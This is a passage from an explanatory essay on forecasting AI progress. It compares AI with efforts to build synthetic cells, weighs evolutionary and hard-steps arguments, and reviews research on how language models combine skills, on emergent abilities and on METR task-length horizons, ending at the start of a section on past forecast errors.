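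Whether a cell appears in time also depends on how long progress lasts before it reverses. If the process wandered, gaining information for a while and then losing it again, Endres calculates that each run in one direction would have to last about 250 million years. With runs of one year, the wait would be about 10¹⁷ years, some ten million times the age of the universe. Both figures are pessimistic because they assume the process moves at only two bits a year, the slowest speed that would succeed with no reversals. The required length of a run falls with the square of the speed. At a thousand times that speed, still far below 100 bits a second, runs of 250 years would be enough.

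The estimate of a billion bits is no more reliable. It is for a modern bacterium, whose ancestors had billions of years to become complicated, and the simulation's code contains redundancies. Endres calls his estimates crude. When he counts only what a network of molecules would need to make simple decisions, he gets between 100,000 and a million bits. The length of a description is also a poor guide to how hard something is to produce. A particular snowflake would take many bits to describe, yet it forms by itself. Endres concludes that life could have arisen on Earth unaided if something in the chemistry favoured progress and protected it. He also leaves open the possibility that another civilisation sent life here, which Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel raised in 1973.

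None of this makes AI look improbable. Developers train a network by making many small adjustments, each in whatever direction reduces its errors, rather than by drawing networks at random until one works. Improvements therefore accumulate from the start. On the early Earth, a process that accumulates improvements had to start by itself, and nobody can yet explain how it did. AI developers would face a similar problem only if they wanted a process that went on improving AI without them.

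### Is self-improving AI like synthetic life?

Klainerman compares AI with the synthesis of life when discussing recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. He writes that the analogy concerns autonomy. A living thing takes materials and energy from its surroundings, and its descendants keep evolving without scientists redesigning them. An AI that matched this would keep improving given only computers, power and data.

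Existing systems do part of this. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes on programming problems. AlphaEvolve proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some that developers use to train the language model it runs on. But people set the goals and tests for both. Klainerman considers a self-sustaining process radically different from improving components under human direction.

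*Bioanchors 2*, an early 2026 essay by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, instead compares AGI to an artificial bacterium and human minds to natural bacteria. The artificial bacterium would have to grow, divide, repair itself, avoid predators and evolve new abilities, but with a design that was very unlike nature's or that its makers reached independently. A natural genome contains very many working ideas, which evolution found through enormous trial and error. Biologists can read the genome without being able to design a different organism that uses those ideas. Some of the genome is redundant or accidental, so designers should have less to do than evolution did, but they can't tell in advance which parts they can skip.

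He expects the same of minds. He offers the analogy to counter comparisons that make AGI seem near, such as comparing an AI system to a student who improves every year. He doesn't claim that the analogy is deeply correct.

Both comparisons need a target that people could recognise if somebody reached it. For biology, Klainerman asks for a stable copying mechanism that passes on variation for natural selection to act on, which is a fairly clear target. For AI, he asks for improvement without continuing human intervention, but he gives no test for when it has begun. Benson-Tilsen sees vague targets as part of the resemblance. He imagines a sceptic who is pressed to name something synthetic cells can't do and says they can't process fructose. A few months later somebody puts the right enzymes into a blob of oil, and the sceptic has to explain why it still isn't alive.

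A commenter on the essay recalls the same pattern in debates about animals. Scholars proposed that tool use set humans apart, then toolmaking, then using tools to make tools, and each time somebody found an animal that did it. People sometimes notice the important difference only after someone has ruled out the obvious ones, so retreats like these are not necessarily a refusal to admit defeat. The commenter also gives a case in which a critic should have given way. A European might have thought writing essential to a large, well-organised society, but the Incas ran one without it.

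Whether a design was borrowed matters most to Benson-Tilsen. The Venter Institute made a living bacterium with a synthetic genome, but it copied the genes, so the bacterium shows little about whether its makers could have designed them. He thinks language models that can program are similar, in that their skill is real but is weak evidence that their makers could design something powerful. This is a fair warning about what an achievement proves, but it may not matter for a forecast. If AI systems can do most research with skills they picked up from people, the date of AGI doesn't depend on whether anyone could have designed those skills from scratch, and borrowing delays AGI only if the skills available to borrow run out.

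Recent mathematics is a partial test of whether AI can do more than repeat its training material. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of manuscripts claiming further results. Klainerman, who works on equations of this kind, accepts that many of the results are correct. Nobody can copy a proof that doesn't exist yet, so the systems must have done more than that. Klainerman replies that famous open problems suit AI particularly well, because people have already posed the question and developed the concepts. He doubts that AI can invent new concepts.

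Feedback usually comes much faster in software than in biology. SpudCell's makers spent a year getting division to work, whereas a program can often test a change to another program within minutes. This advantage shrinks for larger goals, because training a big model can take months and it would take many rounds of improvement to see whether the process sustains itself.

Search is also easier to automate in software. Biologists have automated some of their searches, and directed evolution sometimes finds better proteins than human designers do. But Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could create synthetic life just by applying such a method. Selection requires a way to score each attempt, and he expects poor substitutes for evolution's score to bring only small gains. AI developers have the same difficulty wherever progress is hard to score. Klainerman asks what loss function, the score that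 training tries to improve, would have led to the discovery of calculus or the theory of evolution.

His analogy has its own weakness, because AI avoids much of what makes a cell hard to build. A self-sustaining cell has to make its own ribosomes, membrane and energy supply while using them, and then make a second set. Copying an AI system only requires copying its files to another computer. Klainerman allows his self-improving AI to use computers built by people, which is rather like allowing a synthetic cell to take its ribosomes from outside. By that standard, SpudCell's inability to make ribosomes would hardly count against it.

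His examples of progress in synthetic biology run up to 2026 but omit SpudCell, and SpudCell counts against his claim that the goal keeps receding. Robinson, a synthetic-cell researcher, told Science News that nobody had previously linked DNA to growth and division so that it controlled both. Researchers have therefore made progress in integrating components, not just in supplying them. But SpudCell supports the distinction between directed and self-sustaining systems, because its makers have to provide its ribosomes and mutations. Robinson, who has joined the nonprofit that will develop SpudCell, says the field is still "quite far from a working synthetic cell".

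The team's cell only partly tests the comparison in *Bioanchors 2*, because the team took its genes from a virus and from *E. coli*, as Smithsonian Magazine reports. But the team invented some of the ways the parts work together. The cell feeds by fusing with bubbles of supplies and divides because proteins crowd together on its surface, which bacteria don't normally do. A cell made of molecules unlike those in life on Earth would be a closer test, and Sijbren Otto is among the researchers trying to build one, according to Quanta Magazine.

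### Evolution produced minds, so engineers can

Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers are more hopeful. They argue that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so people can probably produce it too, and before long. Moravec compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anyone built an aircraft.

Human brains prove that matter can think, but they don't prove that engineers will build thinking machines before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that this conclusion relies on two further assumptions: that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard for evolution to produce, and that engineers won't find it extremely difficult to produce anything that evolution could produce without extraordinary luck.

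People can't support the assumption about evolution just by noting that they exist. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced intelligence, anyone who wondered how intelligence arose would live on one of those planets. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can find themselves only in places where observers appeared. Similarly, everyone in a survey of lottery winners will have won, whatever the odds were.

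Philosophers disagree about what a person in this position should infer. Suppose that intelligence evolves on 1,000 planets if it is easy to evolve and on only one if it is hard, and that both seem equally likely beforehand. On the self-indication assumption, she should favour a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it implies, so she should think "easy" 1,000 times as likely as "hard". Shulman and Bostrom note that some people may object that she reaches this conclusion after looking at almost no evidence. On the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Both hypotheses then predict that she will find herself on a planet where intelligence evolved, so her existence doesn't change the odds.

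Other evidence can still help her. If birds evolved clever behaviour separately from apes, the selection effect doesn't explain it, because humans could exist without clever birds. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that such evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence might be exceptionally hard to evolve. They think the evolutionary argument should still make people more confident that human-level AI is feasible.

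The assumption about engineers is no easier to defend. Shulman and Bostrom observe that someone optimistic enough about programmers' ingenuity doesn't need the evolutionary argument. A more concrete version of the assumption is that engineers could rerun evolution on computers. By a generous count, about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at a time. Simulating that many through a billion years of evolution within one year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 performed about 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would barely reach the bottom of the range.

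Engineers could avoid much of the work evolution did. A great deal of natural selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Developers also don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell, because their computers run on electricity. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such work would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵, and a forecast based on rerunning evolution depends almost entirely on that factor.

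### What five locks show about life's early start

Life appeared early in Earth's history. Endres cites evidence for liquid water 4.4 billion years ago and for the last common ancestor of all living things about 4.2 billion years ago, so life took no more than about 200 million years to begin. People often infer from this that life starts easily, but the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in the 1980s, explains why the early start is weaker evidence than it seems.

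The economist Robin Hanson illustrates the model with someone who has one hour to pick five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The easiest lock has one dial with ten numbers and the hardest has five such dials. Nearly everyone who tries will fail. The rare people who open all five within the hour will have spent their time like this:

| Lock | Usual average time | Average time among those who succeed |
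|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| 2 dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 3 dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| 4 dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| 5 dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

On average, they also have about 14 minutes left at the end. They take equally long to open the four-dial and five-dial locks, although the five-dial lock is normally ten times as hard.

This happens because a very hard lock is about equally unlikely to open in any given minute of the hour. If it did open during the hour, then, no minute was much more likely than another. When someone opens n hard locks in a row within a time T, the n moments of success divide T into n + 1 stretches, counting the time left over, and each stretch has the same average length:

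average time per hard step = T / (n + 1)

The formula no longer includes the difficulty of the steps, which affects only how rarely anyone succeeds. For the two hardest locks alone, the chance of opening both within an hour is about one in 2,000.

People can wonder about the origin of life only on planets where every step needed for intelligence has succeeded. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for about 4.5 billion years in total and that intelligence requires five hard steps, of which the origin of life is the first. On planets where observers appear, that step will take 750 million years on average, however improbable it was, and the chance that it takes less than 200 million years is about 20%. If life starts easily, a start that early is close to certain. The early start therefore favours the "easy" view by about five to one, which is some evidence but well short of proof. If the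 origin of life were the only hard step, the chance of such an early start would be only about 4%, and the evidence for the "easy" view would be much stronger.

Kipping published a fuller calculation in 2020 that also treated the time intelligence usually takes to evolve as unknown. He found that the early signs of life favour life starting quickly, even after allowing for the selection effect, while the late arrival of humans slightly favours the view that intelligence is rare.

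The model's estimates can be very sensitive to dates. If there are n hard steps, the time left over should also average T / (n + 1), so it gives a rough estimate of n. Endres expects the biosphere to collapse in about 100 million years, which would suggest more than 40 hard steps. Other estimates are closer to a billion years, which would suggest about four.

In 2025 Daniel Mills and colleagues questioned whether there were any hard steps. They argue that complex life, including humans, may have appeared late because the Earth took a long time to develop suitable conditions. Animals, for instance, could not have evolved before the air held enough oxygen. A step can also look like a unique stroke of luck because the first group to take it left no room for others, or because rival groups died out without leaving a trace. The record therefore doesn't require hard steps, though some steps may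 still have been hard.

The dispute has little bearing on AI, since most of the proposed hard steps, such as the origin of life and the first complex cells, came before brains evolved. AI developers don't have to repeat them. Only the path from simple nervous systems to human thought resembles anything they need to do, and the date of the first cell doesn't show how hard that was.

### Birds, brains and engines

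The brain that evolution produced is extremely complicated, and many people take this as a sign that AI must be far off. Klainerman makes a version of this argument in *AI and the doomsday scenario* (2026), asking how people could design better versions of themselves when they have no idea how they are designed.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo replied to arguments of this kind by supposing that transformative AI required only a simple neural network ten times the size of a human brain. Transformative AI is roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Even if it were this easy to build, human brains would still be as complicated as they are, because evolution would have favoured intricate shortcuts that get the same abilities from a smaller brain and less experience. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and would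 hardly fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators and accidents more time to kill the child. Kokotajlo concludes that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about how hard AI is, since people would see a complicated brain whether AI was easy or hard.

He compares this with flight. In the late 19th century a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, such as how they soar without flapping and keep their balance. Aircraft turned out not to need soaring, and engineers solved the problem of control fairly quickly. Kokotajlo guessed that engines' power-to-weight ratio had mattered most. He had an assistant collect data on historical engines, which showed that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He infers that the Wright brothers' insights and experiments determined who flew first but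 not in which decade.

One historical case is weak evidence, as he says himself. The data are also incomplete, and knowledge of wings and control was improving in the same decades, so we can't conclude from the dates that engines alone set the timing. But his point about complexity doesn't depend on the graph. Listing features of the brain that AI lacks shows very little unless the sceptic can also show that AI needs one of them and that developers won't find it soon.

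The strongest reply, which Kokotajlo sketches himself, is meant to show exactly that. People learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do. An AI would need this ability to run companies or design new chips, because such work offers few examples and mistakes are expensive. Researchers have tried for decades to make networks learn as efficiently as people. Larger networks learn from less data, but if even much larger ones would fall well short of human efficiency, developers will need a new method. They could search for one automatically, as evolution did, but Shulman and Bostrom's estimates suggest that this could take a great deal of computation.

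Kokotajlo called this a good argument but didn't accept it. He had not checked its factual claims and thought some of them were false. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft would need to be as energy-efficient as birds, or that it would take many decades to work out how to control them in flight.

He wants a study of many attempts to build something that already existed in nature, to find out whether flight was typical. The living cell belongs in such a study, and it fits his account badly. Aircraft builders could make their problem easier by waiting for better engines, but cell builders know of no single quantity they could increase to make ribosomes assemble themselves. Their goal is also more demanding. Adamala told Quanta Magazine that her team had built the equivalent of a Wright flyer, while a modern cell is like a Boeing 787. Unlike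 a Boeing, though, a cell must repair itself and reproduce. Neural networks resemble aircraft in both respects. Making them larger and training them longer has made many problems easier, and an AI that does research can rely on people for its chips and electricity.

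## Do AI systems gain complex abilities by combining simple ones?

Language models develop their abilities through training, whereas the Minnesota team assembled SpudCell from parts. Developers adjust the billions of numbers in a network, a little at a time, so that it gets better at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Predicting a paragraph about a collapsed bridge may draw on grammar, arithmetic and some physics, so the adjustments that improve these skills also improve the way they work together. Developers don't build separate modules for grammar and arithmetic, so they don't have to connect them.

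This removes a lot of the work that made OS/360 late. But a model with every skill a task needs may still be unable to do the task. Training may rarely have required it to combine those skills, and in a long task it still has to get every step right, as a builder does. Skills are also less clearly defined than components, since a model that "can multiply" may only be able to multiply the kinds of numbers in the test.

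### Two known facts and a missed connection

In 2022 Press and colleagues asked models in the GPT-3 family questions that required two facts, such as the year the author of a certain book was born. The models often failed even when they could name the author and separately give the author's year of birth. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the share of cases in which a model gets both simple questions right and the combined one wrong. The gap persists in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on a wider range of tasks, such as giving the Spanish for the opposite of a word, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

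The prompts in that study show inputs and outputs without the step in between, so the models have to answer immediately. If a model can write down the author's name first, it has two easy questions to answer instead of one harder one. The gap is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do when it is allowed to write out intermediate steps.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, tested longer chains of steps and let some models write out their work. The tasks were multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and ChatGPT got 55%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

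A lack of practice did not explain this. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, and it became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Showing it every intermediate step during training produced the same pattern. The researchers also kept training two versions long after improvement had stopped, at a cost of $50,000 and $40,000, in case the model eventually learned the general method, but neither version did.

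They concluded that the models were mostly matching fragments of calculations they had seen before. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and a model can learn that without learning to multiply. Its wrong answers then often begin and end with the right digits. Taking this as a sign that the model had nearly learned to multiply would be an example of Bar-Hillel's first-step fallacy.

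Dziri and colleagues also argued that models of this type could be inherently limited on complex problems, because an early error makes the later steps wrong. This broader claim has not held up well. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing proofs of open mathematical problems, which take long chains of dependent steps, and Klainerman, a sceptic, accepted that many of the results were correct. Dziri and colleagues had suggested adding methods for planning and revising answers. Their narrower finding, that imitating solutions to small problems doesn't teach a model to solve bigger ones, has held up better.

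### How reading could teach combinations

A model that could combine skills only in ways it had seen would be of little use, because there are too many combinations for its training text to include. With 10,000 basic skills, there are about 400 trillion sets of four. A training text of a trillion words could contain at most one in 400 of these sets, even if every word began a new set. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) tried to explain how a model could learn to handle combinations it had not seen.

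In their theory, understanding a short piece of text takes a random handful of skills from a long list. In one of their examples, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To tell who feared violence, a reader needs grammar and some knowledge of demonstrations. A model's competence at a skill is the share of comprehension questions it answers correctly about texts that need the skill. Its competence at a combination of skills is the share it answers correctly about texts that need all of those skills.

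The theory takes from experiments a scaling law for the model's average error in predicting text:

error = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the amount of training text. The constant 1.61 is the error that no model can remove, because language itself is unpredictable. If developers increase both N and D tenfold, the rest of the error roughly halves. Arora and Goyal prove that, on their assumptions, competence at combinations of skills then improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

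In the theory, every text requires several skills at once, so a model that rarely makes a mistake about a text must be good at using skills together. Because the texts combine skills at random, the model's few mistakes can't all fall on combinations absent from its training data. This result sounds surprising if one thinks of the model as learning skills first and combining them later.

The assumption of randomness also limits the theory's use in forecasting. In real texts, some skills often appear together and others almost never do, and the rare combinations may be the ones that matter for new technology. Answering a question about a paragraph is also much easier than carrying out a 50-step procedure. The theory makes it plausible that models can combine skills in new ways when they read, but this is consistent with their failing at long multiplication.

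### Practising the parts or the whole

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches models anything new or only makes them more reliable at what they could already sometimes do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed an experiment to distinguish between these possibilities.

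They wrote 25 small functions that alter a string of letters, for instance by removing the vowels or sorting the letters. They gave the functions meaningless names, such as func_16, so that a model could not guess what they did. In the first stage of training, they taught a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, what each function does. In the second stage, they trained copies of that model in different ways, then tested them on combinations of functions that had not appeared in that stage. In a combination, the output of one function is the input of the next.

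| Second stage of training | Correct with two functions | Correct with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating correct solutions for pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model that practised single functions got about 90% of them right. If combining functions added no difficulty and the errors were independent, it should have solved about 81% of the pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%. This shortfall is a fairly direct measure of the difficulty of combining functions, separate from the difficulty of working out each one. In more than half of its answers to problems with three functions, the model ignored the combination, for example by working out only one of the functions. After reinforcement learning on pairs, it never ignored the combination, and its main remaining error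 was a mistake within a single function.

The skill of combining also carried over to Countdown, a different task in which a player uses basic arithmetic to reach a target from a few given numbers, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After Yuan and colleagues trained it to combine string functions, it solved 35%, although it had not practised combining anything in Countdown. A model with the same string training but no grounding in Countdown failed completely.

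This result supports the optimists because it suggests that developers don't have to repeat all the work of integration for every new set of skills. However, only a modest amount carried over, and the improved model solved about 6% of the problems with four numbers.

The mathematics benchmark *OMEGA* (2025) had earlier reported less success at combining skills. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each, but they almost always failed problems that needed two skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that never rewarded combining skills. The model they trained only on single functions did just as badly.

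*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports that explanation. The researchers gave models lists, search trees and similar structures to update, and trained one copy on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Practice on single operations carried over poorly to sequences, which also require coordinating the operations, while practice on sequences largely kept or improved the model's accuracy on single operations.

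The contrast was greatest in tasks that split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. All the models performed the single operations in these tasks almost perfectly. But the accuracy of the model trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero on the whole tasks as the problems grew, which testing only the operations would not have revealed. Training on whole tasks helped considerably, though accuracy still dropped sharply with length.

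The number of steps matters, and so does how they depend on one another. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tracked a model as it learned Countdown. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The model mastered shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Even among trees of equal depth, it remained unreliable on those with most of the calculations on the right, as in a − (b × (c + d)).

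Training on simpler combinations can prepare a model for harder ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training in which the answer to one mathematics problem becomes part of the next. Practice on chains of two problems raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

Researchers disagree about what gets a model to start combining skills. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped a model that had already seen worked examples of chains of two. It did not help a model that knew the separate skills but had seen no chains. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning preserved the ability to combine operations but did not deepen it. In their experiments,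 a handful of worked examples was enough to create the ability if no shortcut gave the same answer, but ten times as many examples had no effect if they allowed a shortcut.

These findings conflict with those of Yuan and colleagues, possibly because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes succeeds. The model in the string experiment practised on pairs, which it could already solve occasionally, given many attempts, whereas the model in *Select and Improve* went straight to chains of three to five. The Avida populations failed in much the same way when only the hardest function was rewarded. If this explanation is right, whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills depends largely on whether training includes combinations the model can already sometimes solve.

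Learning the separate skills first also helps. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model learned the separate skills and was then trained on combinations of them with reinforcement learning. It solved 37% of problems of an unfamiliar kind, compared with 10% for a model that only imitated solutions to combined problems.

All of these experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so we can infer little from the percentages about the largest systems of late 2026. The comparisons between training methods are more likely to apply to those systems. The experiments also suggest a limit. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models learned to merge parts of simulations in programming tasks, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different solution. Klainerman's doubt about whether AI can invent new concepts concerns this second kind of problem.

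### Steady gains that look sudden

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Models of several sizes do no better than chance, and then the next larger size does well. Researchers call these emergent abilities, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. A forecaster who believes in such jumps has little reason to trust any estimate of how far off an ability is.

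Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the jumps often come from the scoring. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains the argument with a score of the form xⁿ. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and the model earns a mark only if every token is right. As its accuracy on each token rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.6% to 3%, 11% and 35%. At 99% accuracy, the share reaches 90%. The model improves steadily, but the improvement looks sudden because the chances of getting each token right are multiplied together, like the chances of each part working in a machine with many parts. Most of the jump disappears if researchers give partial credit.

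Measures that give partial credit can also mislead. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. A model that answers 2724 scores well on a measure that counts how many digits need correcting, because only one digit is wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. The survey also questions the rule Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide whether an ability is emergent. Four models that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have met it, though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

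Others looked for jumps in ability that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks how models perform on two large multiple-choice exams over the course of training. Besides marking answers right or wrong, the researchers measured how much probability the models gave to the right answer. By this measure too, performance improved only after the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level.

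Chance may explain some of the remaining jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks that were trained to add numbers from different random starting points, then tested on longer sums than they had practised. The results fell into separate clusters even on a measure without a pass mark. Whether a run learned to handle long sums was partly luck, as was whether an Avida population evolved EQU. The average over many runs can then rise smoothly with network size while each run either has the ability or lacks it.

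So a sudden jump in a strict score is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model, though such changes do sometimes happen. Developers who record partial success will anticipate many of these abilities.

### Does an AI fail at a constant rate?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, records how often models succeed at tasks of different lengths, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months.

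Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of these results. Suppose that a task is a long series of steps, that failing any one of them ruins the task, and that the chance of failure is the same for every minute of human working time. The chance of success then decays like a radioactive element:

chance of success = 0.5^(t / T)

Here t is the length of the task and T is the 50% horizon. An AI with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. A system that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps in a row, and at 99.5% it has a 50% chance of completing about 138, though the difference would be hard to notice on a short test.

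Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times as long as the 50% horizon for any system. Ord tested this against METR's data for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system when he wrote. Its horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. He thought this was close enough, given how noisy the measurements were.

Later systems fit the constant rate less well. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's usual type of curve to two public releases of its data. On that curve, Ord's ratio of 0.32 between the 80% and 50% horizons corresponds to a slope of about 1.22. The steepest slope among the five leading models in the original release was GPT-5's, at 1.11, a ratio of about 0.29. Claude Opus 4.5's slope was below 1, so its 80% horizon was less than a quarter of its 50% horizon. In the second release, nine of the ten leading models had ratios of a quarter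 or less. For all these systems, assuming a constant rate makes reliable performance look closer than it is.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the failure rate is constant during a task. An analyst had fitted a curve that allows the rate to change, and found that it fell for every model. The curve's parameter k is 1 if the rate is constant and lower if the rate falls. It was about 0.6 for AI systems and about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 implies that the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

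The choice of curve greatly changes estimates of how long a task AI systems can do reliably. If a system has a 50% horizon of ten hours, its 99% horizon is about nine minutes with a constant rate, but about half a minute with k at 0.6. Ord points out that a third curve fits the data slightly better and gives another answer, so nobody knows these horizons well. He was also puzzled by Opus 4.5, which had an impressive 50% horizon but only an average 80% one. He had expected its k to be closer to the human value, but the estimate was similar to that of other AI systems.

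A mix of easy and hard tasks can make a system's failure rate seem to fall over time even if it stays constant within each task, as Ord partly saw in a footnote to his first paper. The curve therefore doesn't show that a system which has got through the first hours of a long project is less likely to fail in the next, though that would be good news for such projects. Suppose the system has a half-life of 15 minutes on half of all tasks and four hours on the other half. Its 50% horizon over all the tasks will be about 45 minutes and its 80% horizon about ten minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The failure rate seems to fall because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

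Zhao proves that no curve of this kind, however precisely METR measured it, can rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Learning more requires data from repeated attempts at the same task. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. If two successes at the one-hour task are more likely than one at the two-hour task, the failure rate must be higher in the second hour of the long task than in the first.

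When Zhao applied this test, no model showed clear signs of a falling rate. For all five leading models in the original release, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. The analysis also rests on assumptions that the data can't confirm, for example that tasks of different lengths have the same spread of difficulty.

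A rise could mean that errors accumulate, as they do when a program's later parts rely on a faulty early one. It could equally mean that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI in ways that human time doesn't capture. Researchers would have to stop the same task at different points, or score it step by step, to decide between these explanations. Zhao lists *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha and colleagues, among the experiments that take this more direct approach.

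Data on repeated attempts also bears on Demski's argument that builders get unlimited retries. Nguyen and Fithian, whom Zhao cites, found that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded in all its attempts at a task or failed in all of them. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. So a system that fails a task will often fail it again, and running it five times helps much less than five independent attempts would. Retries help more when something changes between them, such as the method or the model.

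### Research as a combination of tasks

Research requires choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing and running the code, noticing when a result is wrong and deciding what to do next. AI systems have each of these skills to some degree, so research is a good test of how much combining them adds. METR's tasks leave out much of what research involves. Ord notes that a computer can score all of them, that they involve no other agents and that they place few limits on resources.

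In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set the company two goals. By September 2026 it was to have an AI that could help with research as an intern does, and by March 2028 a stronger one that could work as a researcher. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes how the company uses AI in its own research and announces that it has met the first goal. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that the company defines an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

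If the claim is right, a forecast about a complex capability came true on time. But OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result. The definition also leaves much of the integration to people, who have to turn an open question into well-defined tasks and fit the results together. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing while several agents work on limited pieces of it. It adds that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work the company hands to agents, and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace.

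Zhao's paper is a small example of the same division of labour. By Zhao's account, AI assistants, mainly Anthropic's Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. Zhao decided the main line of the work and checked the proofs and results. Almost every part of the paper came at least partly from an AI, but a person still made the parts fit together. We can't tell how well the assistants would have done without Zhao, because nobody tested it.

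How much this speeds up research depends on the work that remains. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, four spent writing code and six spent choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting them. If agents wrote all the code instantly, the project would still take six weeks, which is less than twice as fast. If they did nine of the ten weeks' work instantly, it would go ten times as fast, and automating half of the last week would double the speed again. A company can therefore automate much of its work with little effect on its overall pace, then speed up abruptly when agents take over one of the last parts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, evidently doesn't consider that a remote prospect. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the company published its account, he warned of the dangers of accelerating progress and called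 on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

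## In which direction have forecasts of technology and AI been wrong?

OpenAI says its forecast of an AI research intern came true on time. Larger collections of forecasts contain errors in both directions. The best-known predictions of AI gave dates that were decades too early, and most large construction projects overrun their plans. But when a researcher began paying people in 2021 to predict AI test scores, their predictions were mostly too low.

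The method of collecting forecasts can determine which errors appear. For example, a list of inventions expected by 2000 can reveal only excessive optimism, because an invention that arrives twenty years before the deadline counts as correct and one that nobody expected isn't on the list. Forecasts of a number on a given date, such as a cost or a test score, are a fairer test because they can be too high or too low.

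### Famous promises

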